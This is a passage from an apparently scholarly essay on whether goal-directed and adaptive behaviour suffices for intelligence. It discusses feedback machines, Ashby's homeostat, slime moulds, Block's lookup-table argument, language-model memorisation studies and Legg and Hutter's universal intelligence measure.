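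The mechanism they had in mind is *negative feedback*. If *g* is the goal and *x* is the present state, the error is *e* = *g* – *x*. A system has negative feedback when the error controls its output so as to reduce the error. When the target lies to the left of the torpedo's course, the rudder turns the torpedo left, and the correction shrinks as the torpedo comes into line. Positive feedback would push it further off course.

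This account treats the thermostat, like the torpedo, as purposeful, but it does not treat every machine that way. A clock runs in an orderly way and its designer had a purpose, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. Engineers design a roulette wheel specifically to have no purpose. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random.

A snake's strike at a frog fits less well. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed it as purposeful, although it is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. They also held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two claims are compatible only because they required signals from the goal "at some time", and the snake sees the frog before it strikes. But if continuous correction made behaviour goal-directed, a thermostat would be a better example than a snake.

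Their medical evidence raises a similar difficulty. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, may look normal at rest. But when the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further from side to side as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that overcorrects as it follows a moving light fails in the same way. The likeness is good evidence that people use feedback to control their movements, but weaker evidence that purpose consists of feedback, since the patient still means to drink the water when the feedback has failed.

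The three men distinguished between simple and complex purposeful behaviour. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse will be. A person throwing a stone at a moving target must predict two paths, the stone's and the target's. They suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. They did not claim that a torpedo was intelligent, so their account supports only the "goal-directed" half of the criterion.

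In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener returned to the subject with the example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was guided by a human driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls. Perhaps it makes none as long as the man keeps running down the road. But if he climbs a tree, a human driver can park and wait for him, or go home and fetch a saw, while a simple homing mechanism can only keep steering at the tree.

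### Ashby's homeostat

Negative feedback also works only if someone has connected the parts the right way round. If an electrician wires the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, the cooling starts at 66 degrees and never stops, because the room never warms back up to 70. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) makes the same point about an automatic pilot in *Design for a Brain*. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons in reverse, it responds to a small roll by increasing it, and keeps doing so. In the late 1940s Ashby built a machine that could recover from such a fault by changing its own connections.

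The *homeostat* had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so that the magnet's position determined how much current the unit sent out. Each unit sent its current to the other three, where it passed through coils and pushed their magnets to one side or the other. The push on any one magnet was roughly

*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃ + *a*₄*x*₄

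Here each *x* is the distance of one of the four magnets from its central position, and each *a* is the strength and direction of that magnet's influence. With some values of *a*, the magnets settled in the centre and resisted being moved. With other values, each movement made the next one larger, and the magnets swung outwards faster and faster.

Unlike a thermostat, the homeostat had a second feedback loop, which changed the values of *a*. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and at each position the connections took values from a table of random numbers. Four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A unit's switch moved only when its magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre. A relay then closed, and the switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

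In the simplest demonstration, a single unit acted on itself, and Ashby reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved to its next setting, and that setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In a demonstration with three units, he reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 3. The switches kept changing settings until the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 had also reversed, which cancelled out his change.

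Ashby also tested the homeostat with complications that nobody had thought of until after he built it. In one test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so they could only move together. The system became unstable and then reached settings that worked. When he gently lifted the fibre away, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

Another demonstration imitated the training of an animal, with Ashby as the trainer. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position, which made the switches step. He had to do this after each of the first two tests. In the next three, magnet 2 moved the opposite way.

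The homeostat meets the minimal reading. It also meets the learning reading, because what happened in the first two training tests improved its behaviour in the other three. But its learning was very limited. Each new setting was no more likely to work than the last, and the machine kept no record of settings that had worked before, so it was unstable when the glass fibre came off even though it had been stable before the fibre went on. It fails the broad reading because its only goal was to keep its magnets near the centre, although it coped with some circumstances that its builder had not foreseen.

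Ashby introduced "purposeful", "intelligent" and "adaptive" as alternative names for one real characteristic of animal behaviour, and he hoped that ultrastability might explain even human adaptiveness. He also argued that living organisms *must* be ultrastable. If an animal behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, something inside it must have changed value and then stayed constant, like one of the homeostat's switches. That is hard to dispute, but it shows only that animals contain something like switches. To show that they set these switches as the homeostat does, he also had to assume that they adapt by trial and error.

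Other people's opinions varied. *Time* magazine reported on the homeostat as "The Thinking Machine", and Wiener ranked Ashby's idea of a random mechanism that finds its own purpose among the great philosophical contributions of the day. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built robot tortoises, compared the machine to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep. When Ashby presented it at a 1952 conference in New York, Bigelow asked how finding an equilibrium at random resembled learning.

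Ashby compared the homeostat to a rat in an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer. The rat was put in a box with a metal floor that gave it shocks until it pressed a pedal. At first it jumped, squealed and bit the bars. After the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. Both the rat and the homeostat tried things until something worked. But a rat can presumably go on to learn a maze without forgetting the pedal, whereas the homeostat lost its old solution whenever it found a new one.

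Ashby himself found the principle inadequate for large systems in which every part affects every other. Suppose each unit has an even chance of reaching a suitable setting, and all must do so at the same time. Four units will need 16 attempts on average, and a hundred will need about 10³⁰. He therefore devoted much of his book to systems whose parts can adapt separately. Asaro observes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the homeostat's model of goal-directed search has become central in artificial intelligence. But programs that search large spaces successfully need some way to avoid trying everything at random.

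### Whether the goal belongs to the machine

Bennett thinks we can learn something from describing a thermostat as if it wanted a warm room and thought that closing its switch would warm it, but he rejects the description as false. The switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this accounts for all the behaviour that the goal was supposed to explain, without any reference to 68 degrees, beliefs or desires. He argues that when one simple mechanism explains everything that a goal does, we should prefer the mechanical explanation.

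He contrasts the thermostat with an animal that hunts for food. The animal runs, digs, climbs, swims or keeps still, and it responds to many different sights, smells and sounds. A physiologist might explain each episode, but no single physiological mechanism covers all of them and nothing else. They belong together because each time the animal did what it thought would get it food. Someone who knows this can predict things they otherwise couldn't, such as that the animal will go after a rabbit in one way or another.

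On Bennett's account, therefore, a system has a genuine goal only if that goal unifies a class of its behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. This is a matter of degree. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue seems to be pursuing a goal. Bennett expects that thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if biologists found that the fly's position controlled the tongue through one fairly simple causal link.

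The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still want to catch them. Bennett replies that such a creature passes his test if many different clues lead it to make the same movement. He sees no strong reason to attribute thoughts and wants to the creature if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement. He also insists that the test depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has discovered it.

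The homeostat probably fails this test too. Its responses look varied, since it cancelled a reversed connection in one demonstration and used a glass fibre in another, but they all follow the rule that the switch steps when a magnet swings too far. Mowrer's rat has a better claim to having a goal, because it could presumably reach the pedal from any corner of the box by whatever movements were necessary.

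However, Bennett's argument is mainly about thoughts and wants, and the minimal reading requires neither. A defender of that reading can agree that the thermostat wants nothing and still call its behaviour goal-directed in the 1943 sense. But "goal-directed" then means little more than "controlled by negative feedback", and it becomes less obvious why such behaviour should be enough for intelligence.

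The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a more permissive view. We take what he calls the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", but this leaves open what it means to have a goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), has used Dennett's idea to answer that question. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay, Sutton considers a system goal-seeking if it is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than of its mechanisms.

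On this view, whether a thermostat has a goal depends partly on who is dealing with it. A resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the room warm, but a technician repairing it needs to know about its switch and wiring. If having a goal is part of being intelligent, the same thermostat could be intelligent for the resident but not for the technician. That is awkward for a sufficient condition, which is supposed to give everyone the same answer. Sutton's test is not arbitrary, though. It excludes a falling stone, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help anyone predict its path.

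In a conversation that AIhub published, Sutton used McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" when he called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". By this definition, a bigger boiler makes a heating system better at achieving its goal but doesn't make the thermostat more intelligent. The thermostat only compares one temperature with two fixed values, so it has very little intelligence, if any.

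Some philosophers think that a system has goals of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the fact that living things, unlike tables or cars, constantly maintain themselves. A heart ought to pump blood because the rest of the body needs it to, and the heart needs the rest of the body in turn. They extend this to behaviour, where habits support one another in a network that the creature's actions maintain. For behaviour to be goal-directed, they require at least that the system start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action when something disturbs it, and end it in a way that makes sense, for instance by recognising success or giving up.

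The thermostat adjusts to disturbances, but it would remain on the wall even if the room froze. The homeostat is more like an animal in one respect, because Ashby intended its 45-degree limits to represent the limits within which an animal must keep variables such as its temperature to survive. But he chose the limits himself, and when a magnet crossed them, the only effect on the machine was that a switch moved.

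If intelligence requires goals that arise from self-maintenance, hardly any existing machine is intelligent, whatever it can do. The idea has some appeal as an account of what makes a goal one's own, but it seems too strong as a requirement for intelligence, since pupils and employees also use their intelligence on other people's goals.

### Slime moulds and other single cells

Living things without a nervous system make the problem harder, because their goals do not come from a designer. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth reported in *Nature* that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* could find the shortest way through a maze. The organism has no neurons and is a single cell with many nuclei, which can grow large enough to see with the naked eye.

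The researchers cut a maze about three centimetres across out of plastic film and laid it on damp agar jelly. They put pieces of slime mould in the passages, and these spread and merged into one organism that filled the maze but avoided the dry plastic. Then they placed blocks of agar containing ground oats at two points. There were four possible routes between the blocks, with a choice of two branches in each of two places. The branches were about 33 and 41 millimetres long in one place and about 44 and 45 millimetres long in the other.

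Over four hours, the slime mould withdrew from the dead ends. Four hours later, a single thick tube connected the two blocks of food by the shortest route. When the organism connected the food, it always used the 33-millimetre branch rather than the 41-millimetre one. It used the two nearly equal branches about equally often. The researchers concluded that cellular material can show a primitive intelligence.

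The slime mould already filled every passage of the maze when the food arrived, so it only had to shrink in the right places, not explore as a rat would. Later mathematical models by Nakagaki and others explain how it could do so. Fluid flows back and forth through the slime mould's tubes. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow thicker, those that carry little wither away, and the shortest route ends up with most of the flow. If this is right, a single mechanism produces all of the behaviour, and the slime mould does no better on Bennett's test than the thermostat.

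Finding a shortest path isn't in itself a sign of intelligence. When two glass plates joined by a few pins are dipped into soapy water, the soap film contracts into a network of very short paths between the pins. Unlike the film, the slime mould supplies the energy for its own movements, so its behaviour is active by the 1943 classification. It therefore has a good claim to meet the minimal reading. The maze experiment doesn't test the learning reading, because it did not examine whether an organism did better after earlier attempts.

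*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond creature that is also a single cell, provides some evidence about learning. Ashby quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings, who directed a stream of coloured particles at one. At first the animal carried on as usual. As the particles kept coming, it bent to one side, then briefly reversed the beating of its hairs to drive the water away, and then contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the particles again, it contracted at once, without first bending or reversing its hairs. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away to make a new tube elsewhere.

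The particles were the same the second time, so the change must have come from the animal's recent past. *Stentor* therefore meets the learning reading at least as well as the homeostat does, and Ashby used it to argue that the two work on the same principle. The evidence supports only the claim that they might, because, as Ashby pointed out, Jennings recorded what the animal did but did not explain physically why it kept the responses that worked.

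### The case for intelligence in simple systems

The developmental biologist Michael Levin is among the best-known advocates of the idea that simple systems can be intelligent. He sees cognition as a continuum of goal-directed abilities that runs from cells and tissues through animals and groups to engineered systems. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) draw on this view mainly as a method for investigating which goals a system can reach and under what conditions, rather than whether it has a mind. They add that this does not require attributing a mind to every adaptive system.

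Levin's strongest evidence comes from growing bodies. His laboratory produced tadpoles whose eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, these parts moved along unusual paths and mostly ended up where they belonged. In other experiments, a brief change to the electrical signals between a flatworm's cells made a piece of the worm grow a head at both ends. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms without repeating the treatment, the pieces also grew two heads. Levin compares this kind of treatment to changing the setting on a thermostat instead of rebuilding the heating.

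He generalises this into a practical test based on what a person has to do to change a system's behaviour. You have to alter a clock's parts, but you can change a thermostat's setting, reward a dog, or give a human being reasons. Experimenters can find out which methods work, so the result does not depend only on how an observer chooses to talk. This improves on Sutton's test because it explains why thinking in terms of goals is useful in some cases and not in others.

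Another argument is that intelligence develops gradually. Every human being began as a single cell, and intelligence did not suddenly appear at any moment in the months that followed. Evolution presumably produced it just as gradually. Anyone who says that intelligence begins at a particular point must explain why it begins there and not a little earlier.

There is impressive evidence that cells and tissues pursue goals in the minimal sense. The argument from gradual change is weaker. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but a newborn is still not an adult. Similarly, a continuum can run from systems with no intelligence to systems with a great deal.

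### Whether the concept becomes too broad

Skin that darkens in strong sunlight changes appropriately with its circumstances. Tanning results from past exposure and protects against further damage, so it comes close to being adaptive even on the reading that requires learning, unless a defender of that reading can explain why tanning isn't behaviour. Migration certainly is behaviour. A young cuckoo's flight from Europe to Africa without its parents is remarkable, but it depends largely on inheritance, so most of the adaptation happened through evolution.

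Such cases support Gignac and Szodorai's complaint that many different factors can lead to adaptation. They were criticising a definition by the computer scientist Pei Wang, in which an intelligent system adapts "while working with insufficient knowledge and resources". But they approve of the words "insufficient knowledge", because these imply that the system faces a problem for which nobody specifically trained it. Ashby made a related distinction when he excluded reflexes such as coughing from his theory because natural selection had already adapted them.

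A more general objection is that a concept this broad has no use. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) raise it against *pluralism*, the view that there are many kinds of intelligence with no common scale, in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Pluralists judge each creature by how well its ways of coping suit its own environment. Every surviving species copes with its environment, so by this standard every surviving species counts as intelligent. "A concept that applies to everything explains nothing," they write. They suggest that pluralists compare other properties instead, such as how efficient a system is or how dangerous it is to others.

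Oldenburg and colleagues' objection goes too far as a general principle. Every physical object has mass, yet mass explains a great deal because objects have different amounts of it. Levin can give a similar answer, since he thinks that systems differ in which goals they can reach and how flexibly. Pluralists can't give this answer, because they deny that a migrating bird, an elephant herd and a slime mould have places on one scale. The objection is therefore strong against pluralism but much weaker against a view that recognises degrees.

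The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, sets out the choice most clearly. He looks for an account that could serve psychologists, biologists and AI researchers alike, without favouring humans, living things or any particular mechanism. He therefore describes intelligence purely by behaviour, and says that an intelligent system shows, often enough, behaviour with four features:

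- It is *general*, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances.
- It is *flexible*, so it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, changing or uncertain.
- It is *goal-directed*, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has.
- It is *adaptive*, so it changes appropriately in the light of past interactions with the world.

The last two features resemble the learning reading, and all four together resemble the broad one. A thermostat is at best goal-directed. The homeostat is also somewhat flexible and adaptive, but it lacks generality, which Coelho Mollo denies to any system that behaves appropriately in only one kind of task. He compares the four features to symptoms, which usually indicate intelligence but may mislead in unusual cases, so he does not offer them as a sufficient condition. His third feature also depends on judging which goals a system "plausibly" has, which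 raises again the disagreement between Bennett and Dennett.

Since generality and flexibility come in degrees, Coelho Mollo considers two views. On the *liberal* view, most or all living and artificial systems are intelligent, though most of them only slightly. On the *threshold* view, a system below some vague threshold isn't intelligent at all, and researchers should set the threshold where it is most useful to them. He prefers the second view. Scientists already have a broad term, "cognition", that may turn out to apply to bacteria and plants, so calling them slightly intelligent as well would add little. And if supporters of the liberal view drew further distinctions to separate a bacterium from a chimpanzee, they would in effect be setting a threshold. He doesn't rule out intelligent plants or fungi, but they would have to show all four features often enough.

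His argument works better for bacteria than for thermostats. On one account he discusses, cognition requires self-maintenance, which a thermostat lacks. On another, it requires internal states that represent the world independently of anyone else's purposes, and a thermostat's states arguably get their meaning from its designers. Calling a thermostat slightly intelligent is therefore not just repeating that it is cognitive. But engineers can already describe exactly what it does as negative feedback, and calling it intelligent doesn't help them predict its behaviour or repair it.

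Levin better explains what science gains, because his approach encourages biologists to look for a stored target in a flatworm's tissues and then try to change it. But to do this they need only suppose that the tissue has a goal, and the experiments would be just as good if nobody called the flatworm's cells intelligent.

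## Block's machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that behaves just as an intelligent person would, but he concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". A defender of the criterion can dismiss thermostats and homeostats by asking for more impressive behaviour, but can't dismiss Block's machine that way.

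### Turing's imitation game

Block argued against a behavioural test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's *imitation game*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine has to pass for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a version of the game. Turing accepted that a machine might think differently from a person and fail the test, so he treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

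Block first revised the test, because human judges are easy to fool. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Someone who is paralysed, or pretending to be stupid, still has this capacity. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than other people.

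### How the machine works

Suppose a conversation lasts an hour and the two parties take turns typing one sentence. Nobody can type more than a certain number of letters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every one in which the second speaker's sentences make sense. To give the machine a convincing personality, the programmers imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

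When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It does nothing else. A version that needs less storage uses a tree with one reply to each remark the interrogator might make at each point.

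The programmers would have to store the timing of each reply as well as its words. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If every answer came equally fast, the interrogator would soon notice.

Block extends the idea from talk to bodily behaviour. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would deny that Martians were intelligent just because they had such eyes. If each picture has *n* dots, there are 2ⁿ possible pictures and 2ⁿᵐ possible sequences of *m* pictures, which is an enormous but finite number. The same goes for the other senses, so programmers could in principle list everything that might happen to a robot in a given period and store a movement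 for each case. The robot would step round a chair, catch a ball or comfort a crying child exactly as a person would, so its behaviour would look goal-directed and adaptive to any observer.

### The argument

Block's argument against a purely behavioural criterion has four steps:

1. A machine that only looks up stored responses could behave, for any fixed length of time, just as an intelligent person would.
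2. How a system produces its behaviour matters to whether that behaviour is intelligent, and merely looking up responses is not an intelligent way to produce it.
3. The machine could therefore behave like an intelligent person without being intelligent.
4. Behaviour alone is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Block presents the first half of that premise, which he calls *psychologism*, as a conclusion. He thinks the machine is obviously unintelligent, and infers that intelligence must depend on inner processes. But a reader who suspects that anything capable of an hour's sensible conversation must be intelligent needs an independent reason to accept premise 2.

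Block gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers this will stop thinking him a genius, so people care how a performance comes about. However, a behaviourist can explain the example without premise 2. If one grandmaster goes home, Jones can no longer play well, so he never had the capacity to play well by himself. Block's machine has no such weakness within its time limit.

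Premise 2 rules out only one way of producing behaviour, so it doesn't require an intelligent machine to work as people do. Block says that if we traded with Martians, read their journals and enjoyed their films, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

### How large the machine would be

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one string, they could hold only one in every 10³²⁰ strings.

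Most of those strings are nonsense, but leaving them out still leaves too many. Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses an estimate that ordinary English carries about five bits of information per word, which gives about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, plausible passages of 100 words.

Block does a similar calculation for an hour-long conversation. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that the conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. In the tree version, only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities, which still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰.

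### Whether the machine adapts

Suppose the interrogator explains that a "blick" is a bright red umbrella, and later asks Aunt Bertha whether she would take a blick to a funeral. The machine replies that red would hardly be suitable. If the interrogator had said that a blick was black, the machine would have answered differently. If the interrogator taught it a word game, it could play badly at first and then better, as Aunt Bertha would. To an observer, the machine's behaviour seems to improve through past interactions, which is what the learning reading requires.

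The machine's list does not change during the hour, but that alone does not show that the machine has learned nothing, because Ashby's homeostat also moved between settings that he had fixed in advance. The important difference is that the homeostat kept a setting because it worked, whereas the programmers wrote Aunt Bertha's improvement before the game began. A defender of the learning reading can require that the experience itself produce the improvement. This requirement excludes Block's machine, but nobody could tell from the conversation that the machine fails it.

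The broad reading also requires success in new circumstances. If "new" means different from anything the system has been trained on or practised, nothing within the time limit is new to Block's machine, because the programmers foresaw every case. The machine would then fail the broad reading even though it never gave a bad answer. Again, an observer would have to know what was on the list to tell that it had failed.

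The machine therefore counts against all three readings if they concern only what an agent does. The learning and broad readings can avoid this objection if they also restrict how the agent came to do it. But a defender who adds this restriction has accepted Block's main point, that behaviour isn't enough without the right kind of process behind it.

### Whether an impossible machine matters

Coelho Mollo, whose account of intelligence mentions only behaviour, replies that the laws of nature rule the machine out. He also doubts that intuitions about such outlandish cases deserve much weight. This doubt has some merit, because people who try to picture the machine probably imagine a big filing cabinet, not an object larger than the universe. Coelho Mollo also treats his four features only as symptoms of intelligence, so a contrived exception does little to undermine them.

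Block anticipated the objection that the machine is impossible. He took his opponents to be defining intelligence, and a merely conceivable machine can refute a definition. If somebody defines a bachelor as an unmarried man under three metres tall, a conceivable bachelor of four metres shows the definition is wrong, even if no man could grow so tall. Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter divides.

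A defender of the criterion can avoid Block's objection by limiting the claim to machines that could exist. McDermott reports that the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing this way, as saying that in the actual world a machine that does well in the game thinks. This restriction is sensible for anyone who has to judge real machines, but the defender still needs to explain why behaviour is a reliable guide in the actual world. The obvious explanation is that no machine of possible size could behave so well without the right kind of inner processes. Behaviour is then good evidence of intelligence because of what it reveals about those processes. Coelho Mollo makes a similar, small concession when he excludes occasional successes that luck explains better.

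### Whether a machine of feasible size must generalise

Shieber agrees with Block that the machine is possible in principle. He therefore adds the condition that an agent must be able to converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which in effect rules out an agent that has memorised its answers.

He argues that the imitation game can show that a machine meets this condition. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it would handle three quarters of 1,000 conversations chosen at random is only about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that succeeds in such a trial can therefore almost certainly handle most conversations, including those nobody tried. To do so from memory, it would need to have stored most of them.

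Shieber generously estimates that the universe could hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. A memorising machine of that size would run out of answers after about 670 bits of conversation, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduced the limit to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time signals take to cross such a large memory. At a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a memory one mile in radius would run out of answers in less than six seconds.

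This is a convincing case that no real machine could pass a serious test by lookup alone. It does not show that a machine that passed would be intelligent, as Shieber acknowledges. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) describes a view that could close this gap. On this view, a compact program could converse so well only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The idea would mean that two programs with exactly the same replies could differ in intelligence, and that the smaller one was intelligent *because* it was small.

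Compactness alone can't be enough for intelligence. A pocket calculator multiplies any two four-digit numbers, more than 80 million pairs, without storing the answers. It generalises perfectly, but only within arithmetic. Unrestricted conversation is much harder to explain without something like reasoning, so breadth combined with small size is strong evidence of intelligence.

Block responds that anyone who adds a condition about storage has conceded his case, since the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. Shieber replies that the game can reveal this inner property. Both can be right, because performance in the game can be evidence of the property without being the property itself. Block also proposed compact machines that he thought arguably unintelligent, such as a robot that predicts a person's every movement by calculating what the person's brain would do. But he later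 told Shieber that this went too far, so it would be unwise to rely much on the example.

### Whose intelligence the list contains

Block says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits is that of its programmers. The criterion, however, attributes intelligence to the agent that shows the behaviour, which here is the machine. A defender of the criterion might welcome Block's claim, since it means that the sensible replies came from intelligence. But an observer can't tell from the behaviour that this intelligence belongs to somebody else, and has to find out where the replies came from.

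If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block argued that this isn't true of every computer program. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents did much to produce it.

The programmers' role can't fully explain why the machine lacks intelligence, however. Block adds in a note that the machine would be equally unintelligent if its list had arisen by cosmic accident. He thinks it is unintelligent because its processing is extremely simple.

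McDermott questions whether the processing is so simple. Suppose that scientists had a computer model of a human mind. Another program could convert the model into a table of its replies to every possible conversation, without any person having thought of them. McDermott regards this table as an optimised version of the model, and concludes that anyone who calls the model intelligent should say the same of the table. He is right that a person should be compared with the whole table, not just the small program that searches it. But a conversion can preserve every reply without preserving the reasoning that led to it, and he and Block disagree about whether that reasoning matters.

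### How much language models memorise

A *language model* is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Much of that writing consists of questions and answers, so such a model might resemble Block's machine, and researchers have measured how closely it does.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, began from the problem that a correct answer doesn't show where it came from. A model that prints the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored them or worked them out. They therefore defined memorisation in terms of compression. The amount of a text *x* that a model *M* has memorised is

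*H*(*x* | *R*) – *H*(*x* | *R*, *M*)

Here *H* is the number of bits in the shortest description of *x*, given whatever follows the bar, and *R* is a reference model that represents the general patterns in such texts. Memorisation is thus the information about *x* that *M* contains beyond those patterns.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can hold by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number adjusted during training). On real text, models memorised particular passages until they were full. With still more text, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns.

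Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds at that size, the model can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of the text. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would be nearly 200 times too big to fit, and it is a tiny fraction of the conversations on Block's list. A language model that responds sensibly to a wide range of new remarks must therefore be generalising.

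Language models do reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave models the openings of documents from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 *tokens* (words or parts of words) exactly. OLMo 3 did so in 1.28% of about 10,000 attempts, and three other combinations of model and data gave rates between 1.04% and 2.15%. If OLMo 3 reproduced a passage at least once, it did so in about seven out of ten attempts at that passage. It worked rather like Block's machine on these passages, but they were rare.

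Testing for exact copying can miss other kinds of memorization, though. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes evidence that models can also piece together memories from similar passages. It reports that how much they rely on memory varies by task, and that their output tends to be more novel in translation and reasoning. The comparison with Block's machine is therefore wrong about language models as a whole, but it may be right about a particular answer, especially to a famous puzzle. To find out whether an answer was memorized, researchers need to know what was in the training data or set problems that could not have been in it.

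## Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence

The broad reading of the criterion relies on vague terms such as "many goals" and "varied circumstances". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter replaced these terms with a formula that scores every possible agent. They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ could not provide it, because an IQ score only compares a person with other people.

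### From seventy definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter began with existing definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy, but they relied mainly on ten, nearly all by psychologists. These included Pintner's and Wechsler's definitions and a version of Sternberg's successful intelligence.

Legg and Hutter found three common features in the definitions of intelligence they studied. Intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment. It concerns success, which implies a goal. Many of the definitions also stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual doesn't know everything about the environment in advance. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

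The agreement among the ten definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, since Legg and Hutter chose them because they shared a similar perspective. Some definitions also needed interpretation. For example, Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" supports the part about goals only if profiting implies having a goal.

Legg and Hutter's definition keeps the goals and adaptation in Sternberg and Salter's phrase and adds a wide range of environments. It leaves out the abilities that many psychologists listed, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities and allow that a machine might succeed through others that humans lack. They treat learning and understanding as implicit in the definition, since an agent without them would fail in many environments.

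The sentence also drops Wechsler's rational thinking, Sternberg's reference to a person's own life and culture, and any reference to awareness. The psychologist James Drever wrote in 1952 that intelligence is present where an individual is aware, "however dimly", that its behaviour is relevant to an objective. Legg and Hutter quote this definition and call it similar to theirs, but they don't discuss its mention of awareness.

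### Agents, environments and rewards

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one illustration, the observation "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3.

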